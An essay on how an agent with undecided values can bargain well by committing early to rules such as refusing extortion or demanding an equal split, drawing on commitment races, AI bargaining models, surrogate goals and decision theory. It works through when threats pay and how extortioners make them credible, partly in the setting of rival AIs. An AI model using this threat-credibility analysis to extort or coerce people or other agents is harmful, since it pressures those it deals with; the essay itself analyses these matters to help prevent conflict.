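# Committing to bargaining rules while leaving values undecided

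## Why might an undecided agent bargain badly, and what is the proposed remedy?

Bargaining theory studies how parties with partly opposed interests divide something that they can share only by agreeing. One of its central ideas is commitment, in which a bargainer limits their own later options. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1956 that such a limit can help the bargainer. If a seller makes herself unable to accept less than a certain price, the buyer must pay that price or leave. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) explain in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* that a bargainer who succeeds in committing to turn down low offers can win concessions even from an opponent in a stronger position.

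An undecided agent, which is still working out its final values, may bargain badly against a rival with settled goals, because the rival can more easily commit early to demands. One proposed remedy is for the undecided agent to commit now to rules for dealing with others, such as refusing extortion or insisting on an equal split, while leaving open its object-level values, meaning its views about which outcomes are good.

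*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) takes up an old distinction by the philosophers John Dewey and James Tufts between people who know what is right but struggle to do it and people who cannot yet say how their various values fit together. The second group is undecided rather than weak-willed, so they need time to reflect, and more resolve doesn't help them.

A whole society might be undecided about its values. Suppose a society is able to settle distant parts of space but chooses to debate for a century what to do with them before it does anything irreversible, a period some philosophers call a long reflection. It has also built a powerful AI to carry out whatever the debate concludes. The AI may be quick and well informed, but when a rival AI with fixed goals proposes a division of resources, the society's AI cannot say what the resources are worth to the people it serves, because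 they do not know yet. According to Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), many people think that consequential or long-lasting agreements should wait until there has been extensive reflection. A society that followed this advice strictly would send its AI into negotiations with nothing decided.

A standard result in decision theory is that an agent choosing alone cannot expect to lose by waiting for free information before it acts. This no longer holds when another party can see that the agent is waiting and take advantage of it.

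### Ada, Ben and 100 units

Ada, who is undecided, and Ben, who is settled, have to divide 100 units of some resource. Each demands a number of units. If the demands add up to 100 or less, each gets what they demanded. If they add up to more, bargaining fails and each gets the disagreement outcome of 10 units. We assume Ada can already tell that more units will serve her better than fewer, whatever she comes to value.

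Ben commits to demanding 70 units before Ada acts, and she sees it. Any demand of hers up to 30 is compatible with his, but anything higher leaves her with 10, so her best reply is 30. If Ben had been sure that Ada would choose her best reply, he could have demanded 89, because she prefers 11 units to 10.

If Ada goes first instead, she can commit to 50 in a way that Ben can verify. He can then demand 50 and get it, or demand more and get 10, so he demands 50. Ada is 20 units better off than when Ben went first, even though she knows no more about her values.

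Commitment goes wrong when neither side sees the other's commitment in time. If Ada commits to 50 and Ben to 70, their demands total 120 and each gets 10. Of the 100 units, 80 go to waste, and Ada would have done better to make no commitment and take her 30. Anthony DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), a research plan of the Center on Long-Term Risk, which works on preventing conflict between powerful AIs, describes two AIs that each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource. Even if neither side is reckless, a delay between locking in and verifying is enough to produce the clash.

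Whether Ada should commit without looking depends on how likely it is that Ben has already locked in his 70. If that chance is *p*, committing to 50 gets her 10 with probability *p* and 50 otherwise, which averages 50 − 40*p*. If she waits, Ben takes 70 and she gets 30, so committing is better when *p* is below one half. If Ben waits, Ada commits to 50 and he gets 50. If he commits to 70, he averages 70 − 60*q*, where *q* is the chance that Ada has already locked in, so committing is better for him when *q* is below one third. If each thinks there is a one in four chance that the other has locked in, Ada expects 40 from committing and 30 from waiting, while Ben expects 55 from committing and 50 from waiting. Both therefore commit, and they clash. Their arithmetic is correct, but each underestimated the chance that the other had locked in.

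A formal model in *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2008) gives a similar picture. Two negotiators can make binding commitments at a small cost. Ellingsen and Miettinen repeatedly eliminated every strategy that does worse than some alternative whatever the opponent does. If attempts to commit never fail, three outcomes survive. One side takes the entire surplus in two of them, and conflict is highly probable in the third. If attempts sometimes fail, only one outcome survives. The probability of conflict in that outcome is the chance that both negotiators succeed in committing, which is the square of the chance that a single attempt succeeds.

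People in a laboratory experiment bargained less aggressively than this. Chlaß and Miettinen had pairs of participants divide 12 euros, with 2 euros for the proposer and nothing for the responder if they failed to agree. When only the responder could commit, theory predicted that she would claim 10 euros and leave the proposer with 2, but responders claimed about half or a little more. When both could commit at the same time, both mostly chose the even split, and in the later rounds hardly any money was wasted. Chlaß and Miettinen think the most likely explanations are reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity. The results are encouraging for Ada if Ben is a person dividing cash with her, but they are much weaker evidence if Ben lacks those attitudes or the resource has no obvious halfway point.

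### The commitment races problem

The general form of this trouble is a commitment race, which Kokotajlo (2019) described in *The Commitment Races problem*. In a commitment race, each side gains by committing before it learns what the other has committed to. The agents prone to these races are "consequentialists" in a narrow sense, meaning that they choose actions entirely by expected consequences and give no weight to how the present situation came about. Kokotajlo calls such agents both bullies and cowards. They will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating, and they give in themselves when someone else has made a credible threat first (unless they have a reputation to protect). Ada behaved as a coward in this sense when she accepted 30 because Ben had already claimed 70.

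The standard example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other must now swerve or crash, but if both do this at the same moment, they crash.

All the agents would be better off if they learned more about the world and each other before committing, but each one does better individually by committing sooner. They therefore race to commit while they still know little. To the objection that an advanced AI would surely foresee a disaster and choose a wiser commitment, Kokotajlo replies that the AI may commit before it has become wise. Even good intentions do not protect it. In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs resolve early on to punish bullying, but they define bullying by slightly different standards of fairness and years later are locked into a war.

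Another objection is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today. Kokotajlo replied that people can hardly bind themselves for life at will, whereas an AI might do so by altering its own code. Others might also find such a commitment easier to believe, and reputation may restrain an AI less if its threats are devastating enough. Kokotajlo was unsure whether commitment races would be a big problem, but argued that the stakes justified more work on preventing them.

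In this argument, who commits "first" depends on the order in which the agents learn about each other, not on the calendar. Suppose that on Monday Ben runs a reliable prediction of Ada's reasoning, finds that she will hold out for 50, and settles for 50 himself. Ada makes her commitment on Friday, having learned nothing about Ben. Ada still counts as first, because Ben's choice depended on hers. This distinction has little practical importance among people, but it matters more among AIs, which may be able to read or run each other's code and so respond to a decision before the other side has made it.

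*Taboo “equilibrium”* (2026), DiGiovanni's follow-up to his earlier work on bargaining, explains how looking at another agent's commitments can hurt the agent who looks. In terms of the example, Ada can avoid a clash by consulting a trusted register of Ben's commitments before she fixes her own. But Ben may have written his rule to demand more from anyone who consulted the register, reasoning that people who look probably mean to adapt. Ada then has to choose between a safe but worse deal and a gamble on a better one, and she may prefer the gamble, depending on her beliefs and her appetite for risk.

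DiGiovanni also doubts that clever agents would avoid clashes just by predicting each other well. Past behaviour is a poor guide when the earlier dealings had lower stakes, and agents can all be rational while reasoning in different ways. He warns against relying on the phrase "moving first", which is shorthand and, taken literally, would suggest that an agent should shut out all information about its rivals. Whether a piece of information puts Ada at a disadvantage depends on what Ben expects her to do with it.

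A reader of Kokotajlo's post made the related point that a commitment has no effect on someone who never learns of it. In Chicken, a driver who wears a blindfold can't see the other driver throw out the steering wheel, so the other gains nothing by doing it. This weakens the first mover's advantage, but a blindfolded driver still has to guess what the other will do, and two drivers who both guess wrong will crash.

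### Fixing the rule and leaving the values open

Ada got 50 units when she went first and 30 when she waited, though her values were equally unsettled both times. Someone with settled values who waited for Ben's demand and then made the best reply would also have got 30. In its strongest form, the argument for a remedy is therefore that Ada bargains badly because she lacks a rule, that this is a separate problem from lacking final values, and that she can adopt a rule now while leaving her values undecided.

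The point about the order of learning helps her here. Ada can study ethics for a century without falling behind Ben in the race, provided that she fixes her rule before she learns what he demands and that he can find out she has done so. (The AI researcher Paul Christiano has made a kindred suggestion about resources, which is to keep deliberation about their use apart from the competition to acquire them.)

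A rule of this kind is a partial commitment. It is a binding constraint on how an agent will bargain, but it leaves open the agent's values and often its exact demands. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) gives the clearest account of where such commitments fit. It divides an encounter between two AIs into two phases.

In the later phase, the agents bargain. Each reports its demands and what it will do if bargaining fails, such as leaving the resource alone or starting a conflict. Each works these out by a procedure it chose beforehand, which DiGiovanni calls a program. A program can take account of the other side's program. One simple version demands everything if it can prove that the other program would eventually give way. Otherwise, it accepts no less than half and fights if the two disagree.

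The earlier phase lasts until both agents know which single program each has committed to. Its length depends on when the agents choose their programs and verify each other's, not on an outside deadline. During this phase, an agent can prepare by thinking more or developing new abilities. It can also open or close the channels through which it learns of the other's commitments. Finally, it can verifiably commit to some constraint on its eventual program without yet choosing the program. DiGiovanni calls these early constraints partial or "meta" commitments. An agent might want some of them in place soon but put off the full choice until it has learned more or can make more advanced commitments.

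His examples show how indirect such a constraint can be:

- An AI hands its future bargaining to a successor that has a surrogate goal, an extra goal adopted so that threats are aimed at it and away from what the AI really cares about.
- An AI hands over to successors trained to follow a particular decision theory, that is, a particular account of how to choose rationally.
- A developer writes strong norms of impartiality or symmetry in bargaining into the document that governs the AI's behaviour, and lets outsiders audit it.

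None of these specifies a number of units, and the norm of symmetry does not even require the AI to know what it will be bargaining over.

An agent in Ada's position may benefit from closing a channel. Suppose she has a sophisticated rule in mind but cannot yet prove to Ben that she will follow it. In the meantime, Ben might commit to a high demand, but only if he expects it to influence her. If he can see that she has no way to learn of the demand, he no longer has a reason to make it. DiGiovanni notes that this is risky, since Ben might try the same thing.

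The model includes delay for agents who need more time to think about strategy or develop their abilities, rather than for agents who are unsure of their values. But it does not require either side to have settled its values, or even to maximise expected utility, so an agent that delays because its values are undecided can use the same structure. For simplicity, the model assumes that every commitment is fully credible and that neither side has private information. It also leaves out reputation and the choices of the AIs' human developers.

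The assumption about credibility matters most for Ada. A commitment is credible if the party it is meant to influence believes it and has good reason to. Ada's sincerity is not enough. If Ben suspects that she will drop her rule when further reflection changes her mind, he may demand 70 anyway, leaving her to choose between 30 and a fight. So the first test for any rule she might adopt is whether Ben would have good reason to believe she will keep it.

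The other test is how much of her disadvantage remains once Ben does believe in the rule. In the example, she gets 30 units by waiting and 50 by going first, so the gap is 20. A credible rule of demanding 50 closes the whole gap if Ben learns of it in time. If there is a one in four chance that he has already locked in 70, the rule gets her 10 in that case and 40 on average, which closes half the gap.

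## Which parts of a bargaining rule can be fixed before values are settled?

To commit to demanding 50 units, Ada only had to assume that more units would serve her better than fewer, whatever she came to care about. Most bargaining rules assume more about an agent's values. Four rules an undecided agent might adopt are refusing extortion, insisting on a fair split, matching a rival's commitments, and softening clashes when they happen.

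### What Ada must know to apply each rule

To refuse extortion, Ada must recognise it. *Extortion and trade negotiations* describes extortion as a sequence of moves. The extorter can leave things alone, which produces the default outcome, or make a threat. The victim then surrenders or resists, and if she resists, the extorter decides whether to carry out the threat. For this to count as extortion, the extorter must like her surrender best and must lose something by carrying out the threat. The victim must prefer the default both to surrendering and to suffering what the extorter threatens. In ordinary haggling, each side threatens only to walk away, which leaves the other no worse off than before.

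Ada can't tell whether a threat would harm her without consulting her values. Suppose Ben says he will strip an empty planet of its metals unless she gives up 20 units, even though doing so would leave him worse off. He is extorting her if she comes to value untouched nature, but carrying out the threat wouldn't harm her if she comes to care only about people's lives.

A bargainer also needs to know what the default is, and people disagree about defaults even when their values are settled. During the Cuban missile crisis, the Americans took the default to be a Cuba without nuclear missiles. The Soviets thought a country was allowed to station missiles on an ally's territory, as the United States was doing in Turkey.

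Philosophers call the default a baseline. *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* mentions several baselines for a passer-by who hands over her wallet, such as whether she expects to keep her money, wants to keep it, or has a right to keep it. Ada can form expectations from Ben's past conduct, but she hasn't fully worked out what she wants or what she has a right to. The choice of baseline matters in Robert Nozick's 1969 example, where a slave owner who beats a slave every day proposes to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer compared with a normal day, but a threat compared with how the owner ought to behave. Nozick proposed using the baseline that the recipient prefers, which is little help when the recipient's preferences are unsettled.

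Still, *Extortion and trade negotiations* gives a reason to think Ada could fix a default early. Having some known default matters more than having exactly the right one, because people adjust to it. But she can't work out from this what would harm her.

A fair split depends on how much each side values the possible outcomes, as well as how they rank them. John Nash's formula, the best known, picks the division that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over the disagreement outcome. It measures gains by how much each side values them, so Ada must know how much she values each extra unit and how fast that value falls as she gets more. The question of defaults also comes up again, because she must decide whether to accept the disagreement outcome as a starting point. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* describes a rival who plans to do as much damage as possible if talks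 fail, only because the rival knows that the victim will agree to split the surplus afterwards.

Ada can write much of a rule for matching Ben's commitments without reference to her values. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* suggests that a bargaining program might respond to whether third parties are watching, whether the other side has committed unconditionally to its demands, and whether the other side checked this program before locking in its own. Matching is harder when the commitments differ in kind. Ada can give up ten star systems if Ben does, but if he promises never to create minds that suffer, she has to decide which promise of hers would be comparable.

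Committing to make clashes less destructive requires an agent to settle the least about her values. In an example from DiGiovanni, two agents bargain over the values of a successor AI. One insists on a 50% share, and the other demands 80% and threatens to set off a doomsday device. They can both keep their demands but agree that, if they clash, each will try to seize control without any doomsday device. They need to agree only on which clash is worse, not on how much worse it is or on what would be fair. Under most value systems, the clash with the doomsday device is worse, although someone who came to prefer an empty universe to one full of misery might disagree. Each side also has to show what it would have demanded without the softer fallback, or the other will suspect it of using the fallback to demand more.

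| Rule | What Ada must know about her values | What else she must know |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse extortion | Whether the threatened act would harm her, and whether giving in is worse than the default | What Ben would do if he had no hope of a concession |
| Insist on a fair split | How much she gains from each extra unit, and how bad disagreement would be | What each side would physically get if talks failed |
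| Match commitments | Which of her concessions is comparable to his, if they differ in kind | What Ben has committed to, and whether he looked at her rule first |
| Soften clashes | Which of two clashes is worse | What she would have demanded without the softer fallback |

### Fixing a rule without the missing answers

Ada can avoid some of these questions by stating her rule in general-purpose resources such as energy, matter or computing power. She can commit to "half the units" without deciding what the units are for. But equal quantities may not be equally useful. If Ada eventually wants a few places near home and Ben wants as much as possible, wherever it is, a half share of everything suits neither of them until they trade. Some goals also can't be met with a share of resources. If Ada concludes that what matters most is that nobody anywhere creates suffering minds, owning half the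 units won't achieve it. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow has also argued that some standard arguments for thinking more resources help with most goals may fail if we know nothing about those goals.

Alternatively, Ada can commit now to a function, such as Nash's formula, and fill in her values later. This uses everything she learns about her values, but it also gives her a reason to misreport them. Under Nash's formula, a bargainer gets less if the value she places on extra units falls quickly. Kıbrıs (2002), in *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining*, explains that an agent can therefore gain by declaring that it falls slowly. If everyone knows which outcomes each side prefers but not how strongly, each side's best strategy is to exaggerate this as far as possible, whatever the other declares. When both sides do so over a single divisible good, they end up splitting it equally, so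 Ada may gain nothing by committing to Nash's formula rather than to "half the units".

The results are more complicated when there are several goods and neither side knows the other's preferences. Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, treated the reports as moves in a game and considered a class of formulas that includes Nash's and a rival one by Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky. Sobel proved that if the two sides could have reached a division by starting with equal incomes and trading at market prices according to their true values, then some pair of reports produces that division and leaves neither side able to gain by changing its own report. Other pairs of false reports can lead to wasteful divisions. Kıbrıs notes that a planner could guarantee the market-like result by accepting only reports in which each further unit of a good is worth as much as the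 last. Ada could write this restriction into her rule at the start, but then she couldn't report to Ben that her hundredth unit matters less to her than her first, even if that were true.

Restricting the form in which Ada reports her values does not completely remove the temptation to favour values that would get her a better deal. A person with a long record of caring about forests can't easily claim to care only about metals. Ada has no such record, and Ben cannot know whether she reached her values by reflecting or by working out which ones would get her a better deal. She might not know either, because an agent who stands to gain from a conclusion can drift towards it without lying.

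The remaining option is for Ada to leave the missing answers to a judge she trusts, such as a successor or a future council, who will rule on whether a given act was extortion. This handles cases she cannot describe in advance. But Ben has to believe that the judge will not simply side with her, and he has a motive to influence the judge. Delay is also a problem, since a ruling that comes after a century of debate is too late for a threat that expires tomorrow. And Ada has to choose the judge now, using her present idea of good judgement.

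### The objection that the rules are already value judgements

The difficulty with choosing a judge applies to all the rules. Ada has put off deciding which outcomes are good, but she can't adopt any rule about threats or fairness without taking a position on other philosophical questions that are just as open.

An agent's decision theory is one part that can be fixed before her values are settled. On causal decision theory, an agent picks the act with the best effects from now on, so once someone has made a credible threat, she should pay if that is better for her than suffering it. On functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed, she should choose as if she were determining the output of her decision procedure everywhere it runs, including in other people's predictions of her. A blackmailer who predicts that she will refuse has no reason to threaten her,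 so she should refuse. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz considers this theory's recommendation about blackmail "insane".

Ada can't ignore the dispute, even though a causal decision theorist can also see the benefit of committing to refuse before any threat arrives. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) explains that such an agent would bind itself to do whatever would have had the best effects as judged at the moment of binding. It would then do well in dilemmas that begin afterwards, but not in those that began earlier. If Ben predicted Ada's behaviour from a scan made before she signed, nothing she does now can change the scan, so causal decision theory gives her no reason to make her refusal cover threats based on it, but functional decision theory does. Two people could therefore both sign a rule called "refuse extortion" and disagree about which threats it covers.

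An agent with a poor decision theory will not necessarily correct it by thinking harder. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* describes an agent that follows causal decision theory and already has a copy. The two will choose alike, but the agent treats the copy's choice as independent of its own, so it sees no reason to change how it decides. Ada also can't test decision theories by asking which agents do best. In *Winning isn't enough*, Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024) argue that "winning" offers very little guidance, because we can't say what counts as winning without first making substantive assumptions.

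Ada could admit that she is unsure and try to act sensibly anyway, but there are competing ways to do this too. In Newcomb's problem, you can take only a closed box, or take both it and an open box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box only if it expected you to leave the open one. In a comment quoted in *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder*, Brian Tomasik pointed out that choosing correctly is worth about $999,000 if taking only the closed box is right, and $1,000 if taking both is right. Someone 99% sure that taking both is right would still take only the closed box if she weighted each theory by its stakes, because 1% of $999,000 is $9,990 and 99% of $1,000 is $990. She would take both if she followed the theory she found most likely. Ada faces the same choice of method when she is unsure whether refusing a threat is rational.

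She also needs a view of what would count as a catastrophic mistake. Suppose she commits to 50 because she thinks it unlikely that Ben has already locked in 70, and they clash. Whether she made a mistake depends on whether her estimate was reasonable. But she may have avoided checking whether he had, because looking at Ben's commitments can weaken her position.

In 2025 DiGiovanni named such matters "wisdom concepts". These are concepts where our views help determine what we count as a catastrophic mistake, and where there is no clear objective test of which views are more correct. Examples include decision theory, the standards for rational belief, and how to act when unsure of one's own principles. DiGiovanni argues that people cannot leave all thinking about these concepts to wiser AIs, because the first AIs they rely on will already have some attitudes, which will shape their successors'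 decisions. An AI's success on tasks with checkable answers is weak evidence that it has attitudes we would endorse. In an imagined dialogue, two highly capable copies of an AI try to settle such a question by asking what their developers' views would be if idealised, but they get stuck on what "idealised" means.

*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, a 2026 experiment on the language model Kimi K2.6, provides some evidence that early attitudes can depend on accidents of training. The model played a game in which each player chose whether to give up one point so that a copy of itself would get two. Each attempt was scored against the others in its group, so one that cooperated could never beat the group's average, and training gradually favoured selfish play. Afterwards the model was 3.4 times as likely to name causal decision theory as the correct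 theory. On a set of 130 questions, 24 answers moved from favouring only its rival, evidential decision theory, to favouring only causal decision theory, and two moved the other way. The setting was deliberately artificial, and further training might easily reverse the effect. The experiment supports the claim that starting attitudes are easy to shift, but not the stronger claim that they persist through generations of successors.

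A rule about threats can also conflict with ordinary moral views. *Extortion and trade negotiations* points out that people can use extortion to obtain fair treatment, and that many boycotts of the American civil rights movement would count as extortion on some choices of default. If Ada resolved never to give in to extortion, she might have to resist a just demand.

The best reply is that the rules are value judgements, but this doesn't defeat the remedy, because a rule can depend on some values and leave most others open. Someone who thinks pleasure is the only good and someone who thinks wilderness is sacred can both insist on half the units. A society that adopts this rule can still spend its century debating what to do with its half.

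The strength of the reply depends on which final values would make Ada regret a rule. She would regret agreeing to soften clashes only if she came to prefer the worse clash. She would regret refusing extortion if she concluded that preventing the threatened harm is worth almost any sacrifice, and she may not be able to rule that view out. DiGiovanni's argument gives her a reason to think through a few such questions before she signs, at least in outline, but the delay gives Ben more time to lock in his 70. In the example, each percentage point this adds to the chance that he has already done so lowers her average payoff by 0.4 units.

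## Does refusing to yield to extortion work?

Suppose Ben demands 20 of Ada's units and threatens to destroy 40 of them if she refuses. He would lose 5 units and gain nothing by carrying out the threat. Ada loses 20 units if she yields, or 40 if she refuses and he carries it out. If she considers only what happens after the threat, she should yield whenever she thinks he is more than 50% likely to carry it out. The argument for refusing is that a rival who expects her to refuse has no reason to threaten her.

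### When a threat pays

Let *q* be the chance that Ada yields, and assume that Ben always carries out his threat if she refuses. By threatening, he gains 20 with probability *q* and loses 5 with probability 1 − *q*, so he expects to gain only when 20*q* > 5(1 − *q*), or *q* > 0.2. If Ben knows that Ada never yields, he expects to lose 5 by threatening her, so he doesn't threaten her and she loses nothing by having this policy.

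Ada could even yield to one threat in ten, since Ben would still lose an average of 2.5 units per threat. Her leeway depends on how much he loses by carrying out a threat. If he lost 20 units, she could yield to just under half of his threats, but if he lost only 1, she could yield to fewer than 5% of them.

*Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* gives three rough conditions for extortion to work well. The threatener must stand to gain more than he would lose by carrying out the threat, the victim must lose less than half as much by yielding as from the threatened harm, and that harm must exceed the threatener's own loss from carrying out the threat. The last condition follows from the other two when the threatener gains what the victim loses by yielding, as he does here. Ben stands to gain four times what he would lose, but his demand is exactly half of the harm he threatens,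 so the case is borderline. He could make yielding more tempting by demanding 10 units, but he would then gain on average from threatening only if Ada yielded more than a third of the time.

Ada can also try to make Ben lose more by carrying out his threat. A companion essay, *Factors of extortion scenarios*, points out that if a victim is certain to retaliate, the effect is the same as if the threat itself took more resources to carry out. If Ada could reliably destroy 15 of Ben's units in return, he would lose 20 in total by carrying out a threat she refused. But Ada may lose something by retaliating too, and preparing to retaliate can look like preparing to make threats of her own.

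The calculation assumes that Ben carries out every threat Ada refuses, although by then he has nothing to gain from it. In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, the strategist Daniel Ellsberg (1968) treated credibility as the threatener's central problem, since carrying out a threat usually hurts the threatener and victims therefore have reason to doubt it. A threatener can respond by binding himself irrevocably, by staking something he will forfeit if he backs down, by leaving the victim unsure what would be rational, or by appearing irrational. Bluffing also reduces the threatener's expected losses. If Ben carried out only half of his refused threats, he would lose 2.5 units per refusal on average, and he would gain overall from threatening Ada if she yielded more than one time in nine. To deter a bluffer, Ada has to refuse more often, though she also loses less per refusal on average.

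Two agents who could predict each other perfectly might still get into this situation. Ben might foresee Ada's refusal and give up, but *Factors of extortion scenarios* finds it just as plausible that he verifiably binds himself to follow through and that Ada foresees this and yields. Better prediction may even hurt the agent who has it, just as consulting a register of Ben's commitments could hurt Ada.

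### Rivals who threaten regardless

Ada's policy affects only rivals who take it into account. Others may have committed to their threats before they learned about her, or may wrongly expect her to give in. Let *r* be the share of rivals who will threaten her whatever her policy, and assume that they all carry out refused threats. If Ada always refuses, only these rivals threaten her, and she loses an average of 40*r* units per rival. If she always yields, every rival threatens her, and she loses 20 units per rival. Refusing is therefore better only when *r* is below one half.

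With ten potential threateners, two of whom threaten regardless, refusing costs Ada 80 units in total and yielding costs her 200. If six threaten regardless, refusing costs her 240. She can do slightly better by yielding just under one time in five, which deters the same rivals and reduces her average loss to the others from 40 to about 36. (Some people propose a similar kind of randomising in response to unfair offers.)

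The break-even share of undeterrable threateners is the demand divided by the threatened harm, so it falls as threats get worse. If Ben demanded the same 20 units but threatened something worth 400 to Ada, refusing would be better only if fewer than 5% of potential threateners were undeterrable. A rule of refusal is therefore riskiest against the most harmful threats.

Ada could refuse the deterrable rivals and yield to the rest, as a driver swerves to avoid a rolling boulder because it will keep rolling whatever the driver's policy is. But if Ben sees that she yields to immovable rivals, he has a reason to act like one, perhaps by sending a representative who has no authority to negotiate. The share *r* then grows because of her policy. To prevent this, she would have to refuse rivals who made themselves immovable in order to influence her and yield only to those who were immovable for other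 reasons, but the two can look the same from the outside.

Attacking somebody who is known never to yield can be worthwhile if it makes other victims more likely to yield. In *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters*, Stuart Armstrong considers an extorter with twenty targets. If one refuses, punishing that one shows the other nineteen that the threats are real. In our example, each extra target who yields is worth 25 units to Ben, because he gains 20 and avoids losing 5 by carrying out the punishment. Ben therefore benefits from destroying Ada's 40 units if it makes each of the other nineteen just over one percentage point more likely to yield.

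The situation reverses when there are many potential extorters and only one target. Armstrong's example is a government that refuses to negotiate with terrorists. Giving in would encourage further threats, and the terrorists have no other targets who might be swayed by seeing a threat carried out. When there are many extorters and many targets, both sides have reputations to build, and Armstrong expects several stable patterns of behaviour to be possible. Ada's policy is therefore much safer if she is the only target worth threatening than if Ben is making the same demand of all her neighbours.

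### Telling extortion from hard bargaining

Ada has to decide which demands her policy covers. If it covers too few, Ben can design threats that fall outside it, but if it covers too many, she will turn down ordinary business. For example, a lender that warns a borrower to pay the mortgage or lose the house would take the house anyway to recover its money, so a borrower who refuses on principle loses the house without deterring anyone.

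Whether a proposal is a threat depends on the baseline it is compared with, not just its wording. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that "your money or your life" could come from a robber or from a company that sells a life-saving drug. In both cases, the person dies if she keeps her money. But the robber proposes to make his victim worse off, since people who keep their money can normally expect to live, while the company doesn't, because its patient was already dying.

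Nozick's 1969 essay on coercion shaped most later work on the subject. Roughly, Nozick held that one person coerces another if he credibly tells her he will make some action less attractive to her, and she avoids it partly for that reason. By this definition, coercion happens only if the victim complies. Ada needs to recognise a threat before she decides whether to comply, so she still needs a baseline.

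Later philosophers proposed other baselines. Michael Gorr thought that the recipient's preferences should decide every case. But most people would prefer free electricity, so by his test a company that cut off customers for not paying would be threatening them. Under Alan Wertheimer's test, a proposal is coercive if the proposer would leave the recipient worse off than she ought to be and she has no reasonable choice except to give in. For the legal scholar Mitchell Berman, a proposal is bargaining if the threatened act is permissible and extortion if it isn't. He accepts exceptions, such as nuclear deterrence, where it might be permissible to threaten something that it would be wrong to do. Wertheimer's and Berman's tests are less useful to Ada, who hasn't decided what she or Ben has a right to, than to a court, which can look up people's rights.

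A view of coercion that leaves morality out might not give Ada the right rule either. Kiener explains in the encyclopedia entry *Coercion* that supporters of such views count both a robber's threat to shoot and a police officer's order to drop a gun as coercive. Ada presumably doesn't want a rule that commits her to disobeying the officer.

Harry Frankfurt's test looks more promising for Ada. *Coercion* (2026), a university handout, says Frankfurt objects to using the normal course of events as a baseline because a merchant who raises prices leaves customers worse off than before, but is only making them a poorer offer. Frankfurt's baseline is instead what would happen if the person making the proposal weren't there. Without Ben, Ada's 40 units would be safe, so he is threatening her. She can work this out without a moral theory. But the test fails when they are dividing something both of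 them claim. Without Ben, Ada could take all 100 units, but she gets only 10 if he refuses to sign an agreement, so even his demand for an equal split would count as a threat.

Another test for extortion is whether Ada would have done better if Ben had known all along that she would not respond to his demand. This test correctly counts his threat to destroy her units as extortion. It also seems to exclude ordinary trade, since a shopkeeper who knows that you never pay won't sell you anything. But suppose one of two housemates does all the chores and threatens to stop unless the other does half. The other would have been better off with a known policy of never doing chores, so this reasonable request counts as extortion under the test. The same problem arises with the 100 units. If Ada could have got 70 by being known to refuse anything less, then Ben's request for 50 also counts as extortion.

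Any test that relies on a default gives negotiators a reason to dispute the default. Armstrong's *Extortion and trade negotiations* gives several examples. A negotiator might say he is happy with the terms but can't be sure of controlling his army when it arrives, which presents an attack as something that will happen by itself. In a pay dispute, a union may treat decent wages as the default, while managers treat a profitable company as the default. A photographer who sells an adulterous couple pictures of themselves looks like a blackmailer, but he may have caught them by accident while photographing someone else.

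Bargaining theorists have the same difficulty. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) considers what should count as the outcome if there is no compromise. A natural choice is an equilibrium in which each party pursues its own interests. Nash instead suggested a "threat point", where each party chooses what it would do after a disagreement so as to improve its bargaining position. Starting from the threat point can lead to a bargain that is worse than an ordinary equilibrium. If Ada accepts whatever Ben threatens as the default, she may therefore lose more by bargaining than she would have without it.

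In *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters*, Armstrong tries to distinguish extortion from brinksmanship by the consequences of a bad reputation. Someone known for wrecking deals gets fewer and worse offers because other people can trade elsewhere, which an extorter's victims can't do. By this standard, Ben is extorting Ada if he would gain from carrying out his threat even against someone he knew would refuse. A reader objected that a dominant buyer such as Walmart can drive hard bargains very successfully. Armstrong replied that this is closer to extortion, since a small supplier with only one possible customer can't walk away. Suppose the buyer must spend $1 to investigate each supplier, and none will sell for less than $10. If the buyer turns down an offer of $10.50 and publicises the refusal, it will pay at least $11 elsewhere, but it gains a reputation that frightens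 other suppliers. So whether a refusal to trade counts as extortion can depend on how many other customers the supplier has.

Ada can still recognize threats in some cases. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, describe a threat as an action that would harm the victim and that the threatener would otherwise have no interest in taking. Ada can investigate whether Ben would otherwise be interested without knowing her own values, and she can measure harm by counting the units she would lose. Her rule could be to refuse whenever Ben proposes to destroy her units at a loss to himself and would have left them alone if he had no hope of a concession.

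This rule covers the case at the start of the section, but Ben could try to change what counts as normal. If he destroyed some of Ada's units every month, sparing them one month would look like an offer. Ada could prevent this by fixing the baseline at a date before he had any reason to influence her. The rule also doesn't cover threats to things she can't count in units, such as untouched planets or the welfare of other minds. Being undecided protects her a little from these threats. *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* mentions that hiding one's values makes it harder for a threatener to find the most effective threat. Ben can't discover what Ada cares about most if she doesn't know it herself, though he can still threaten several things at once.

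### A constraint against being exploited

In the comments on the commitment races post, Kokotajlo proposed a broader version of this rule. An agent would choose actions by their expected consequences, but with a nearly absolute constraint against being exploited. A classifier would score each action the agent considered on whether taking it would amount to being exploited, and the agent would avoid actions that scored too high.

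The classifier has to draw the same line that has given philosophers so much trouble, and it has to do so against rivals who are looking for mistakes. Kokotajlo recognised that rivals might find forms of exploitation that it missed, and that it might make the agent wasteful or clumsy in other ways. But Kokotajlo thought that these problems might be manageable. A rival who could simulate the agent in enough detail to search for loopholes would probably win anyway, and the classifier could treat any such search as exploitation, provided that the agent knew about it. (Kokotajlo also suggested letting the agent revise the classifier over time.)

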